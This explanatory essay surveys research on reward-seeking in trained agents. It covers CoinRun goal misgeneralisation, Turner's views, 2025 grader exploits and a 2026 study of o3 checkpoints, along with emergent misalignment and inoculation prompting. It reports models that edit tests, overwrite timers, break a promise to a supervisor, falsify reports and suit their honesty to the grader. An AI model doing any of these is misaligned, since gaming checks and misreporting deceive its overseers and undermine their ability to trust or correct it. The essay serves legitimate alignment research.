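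In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Unlike the ferry's designer, this game's designer rewarded only the goal itself, but the agent still learned to value keys, which were just a means to it.

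The CoinRun agent did not even maximise its own estimate of future reward. An actor chose its actions, and a critic predicted its future reward. The critic predicted the most reward beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, leaving the place where the critic predicted the most reward.

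More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

### Whether the exploits of 2025 refute Turner

The CoinRun agent had no way to learn what reward or a grader is, but language models are trained on text about both before reinforcement learning begins. By 2025, METR and others had found o3 and other models exploiting their graders, and people asked Turner whether this showed that reward was the optimisation target after all.

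In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes reward optimisation, where an agent tries to raise the numerical signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, where it finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as storing the expected answers to unit tests. He argues that almost all the observed exploits are specification gaming, so they don't show that agents are optimising reward. He also notes that the models in Denison's experiment rarely rewrote their own reward code. This is only modest support for his view, because an agent can aim at reward without tampering with it.

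Turner withdraws one of his earlier arguments. He had assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen any tendency to seek it. But a language model already has the concept of reward, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

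Some commenters questioned whether the distinction matters. One argued that o3 aims to "solve the task", but its idea of the task includes tampering with the testing code, and so is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Another pointed out that the two kinds of agent act alike unless they have a chance to overwrite the reward itself. A third replied that the distinction matters for planning, because protecting the reward function is more important if the agent wants the reward for its own sake.

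In one borderline case, a model told to minimise a program's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. One commenter thought this looked more like reward optimisation than specification gaming. Another disagreed because the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function.

Turner seems right that the exploits don't show that models value reward for its own sake, since a model could hardcode answers out of habit. But they don't rule it out either. As he acknowledges, different motives can produce identical behaviour, and a model that writes about getting a higher reward may mean several things by it, so more examples of cheating won't settle the question. A better test is to change what the model believes about the reward and see whether its behaviour changes.

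### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, carried out such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's because it includes a model that pleases the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

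A model that serves the developer's intent and one that serves the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. More varied training worked for CoinRun because designers could separate the coin from the end of the level. It may not help here, because the grader's judgement determines the reward and designers can't separate the two. A reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly will score well however many cases designers add.

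The team conveyed what the grader wanted through synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training the model further on invented articles, memos and manuals written as though some claim were true. They couldn't rely on telling the model in a prompt, because it might not believe the prompt, or might recognise a test and do what it thought the tester wanted. Most of the claims were about harmless points of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a comprehension, a more compact form. The documents described only what people or graders prefer, so the model had no AI behaviour to imitate.

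Instilling a single belief gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may have inferred that users prefer them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted them. The team therefore gave two copies of each model opposite pairs of beliefs:

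- copy A learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops;
- copy B learns that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

grader gap = share of copy A's programs with comprehensions − share of copy B's programs with comprehensions.

A model that follows the grader's preferences has a positive gap, one that follows users' preferences has a negative gap, and one that follows neither has a gap of about zero. The team averaged across tasks using log-odds, a scale on which a change from 50% to 60% counts the same as one from 98% to 98.7%. This keeps the effect visible even when the model already uses a style almost every time.

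To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team attributes this to the weak training of that model, which had started from one that already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but the check did not fully succeed.

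### What the experiments found

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. The team made 36 fine-tuned models from each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party it was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some other tasks.

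The team then replaced programming style with honesty. In one scenario, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to complete its coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
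|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. The copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time believed that its developers wanted the task completed and that only the grader wanted honesty. A model like this could therefore do very well on a test of honesty even though its honesty depended on what it thought would earn reward. The late checkpoint showed a similarly large difference in a second scenario, where it could falsify reports to regulators, while the early one showed only a small difference.

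The team also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, the average grader gap in the use of comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The fine-tuning documents never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why the models also became more likely to change their programming style to suit the grader.

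Højmark and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, which the team did not check for broadly. The documents about one party may also have been more convincing than those about another, which could distort the size of a gap but would not explain why it grew between checkpoints. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, but the team examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. The team also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the documents had failed.

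These results don't describe o3 as released, because the checkpoints had no safety training. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that safety training had mixed effects on a related behaviour, reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, the share of samples with such reasoning fell from 55% to 3% in a log-falsification scenario, and misconduct fell from 95% to under 1%. On an impossible coding task, the share with such reasoning fell only from 62% to 58%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the log-falsification scenario became honest for the right reasons or merely stopped putting such reasoning into words.

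Newer models provide related evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model must have been using that representation to earn some of its reward.

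None of this quite shows that the models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise both completed the coding task and satisfied the grader, and both programming styles produce working code. In an example closer to his definition, a late o3 checkpoint had to give a random odd number, but stray text described a grader that rewarded even ones. It answered 4, which would earn the reward without completing the task. However, this is a single transcript that the team chose for illustration, and Turner's definition requires an agent to make this choice reliably. Still, the experiments are evidence against assuming that reward generally has only a minor influence on what trained models do.

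### When learned cheating spreads

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model more than the behaviour it rewards. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model rewarded for cheating during training also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Højmark and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task.

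MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that they could reduce the spread by telling the model during training that the exploit was permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learns to exploit the grader, but doing so no longer goes against what its developers appear to want. This fits Turner's account of reward, in which training strengthens whatever tendencies led to the rewarded action. Training may strengthen the model's willingness to break rules if it believes the exploit is forbidden, but only its willingness to do what the prompt permits if it believes the exploit is allowed.

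A later study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found the same pattern. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to exploit their graders, and it did not rise in training runs where they never learned to do so. Models whose training prompts presented the exploits as acceptable learned them, but had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had not learned them.

*Shallow Beliefs* then tried to replace the prompts with synthetic documents that taught the model that exploiting a grader is compatible with being aligned. The model adopted this belief in the sense that it defended the claim in debate and under hostile questioning, and it described its own exploits more favourably. But unlike the prompts, the documents did not prevent misalignment from spreading.

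This result is also relevant to the work of Højmark and colleagues, who used the same kind of training to instil beliefs. If a model can profess a belief without acting on it, a small grader gap is weak evidence that the model doesn't seek reward. The large gaps are harder to dismiss this way, since the model's behaviour did change with the beliefs.

Reward-seeking does not always come with this wider misconduct. OpenAI ran some of MacDiarmid's evaluations on o3 during its capabilities training and found no misaligned behaviour in them, although the model was reasoning more and more about reward. Successful cheating stayed very rare in that training, which may be why the wider misconduct did not develop.

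Inoculation prompting also has risks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A developer who permits an exploit during training therefore can't rely on ordinary tests to show that the model has learned nothing worse. It seems safer to find the exploit and stop rewarding it, where the developer can.
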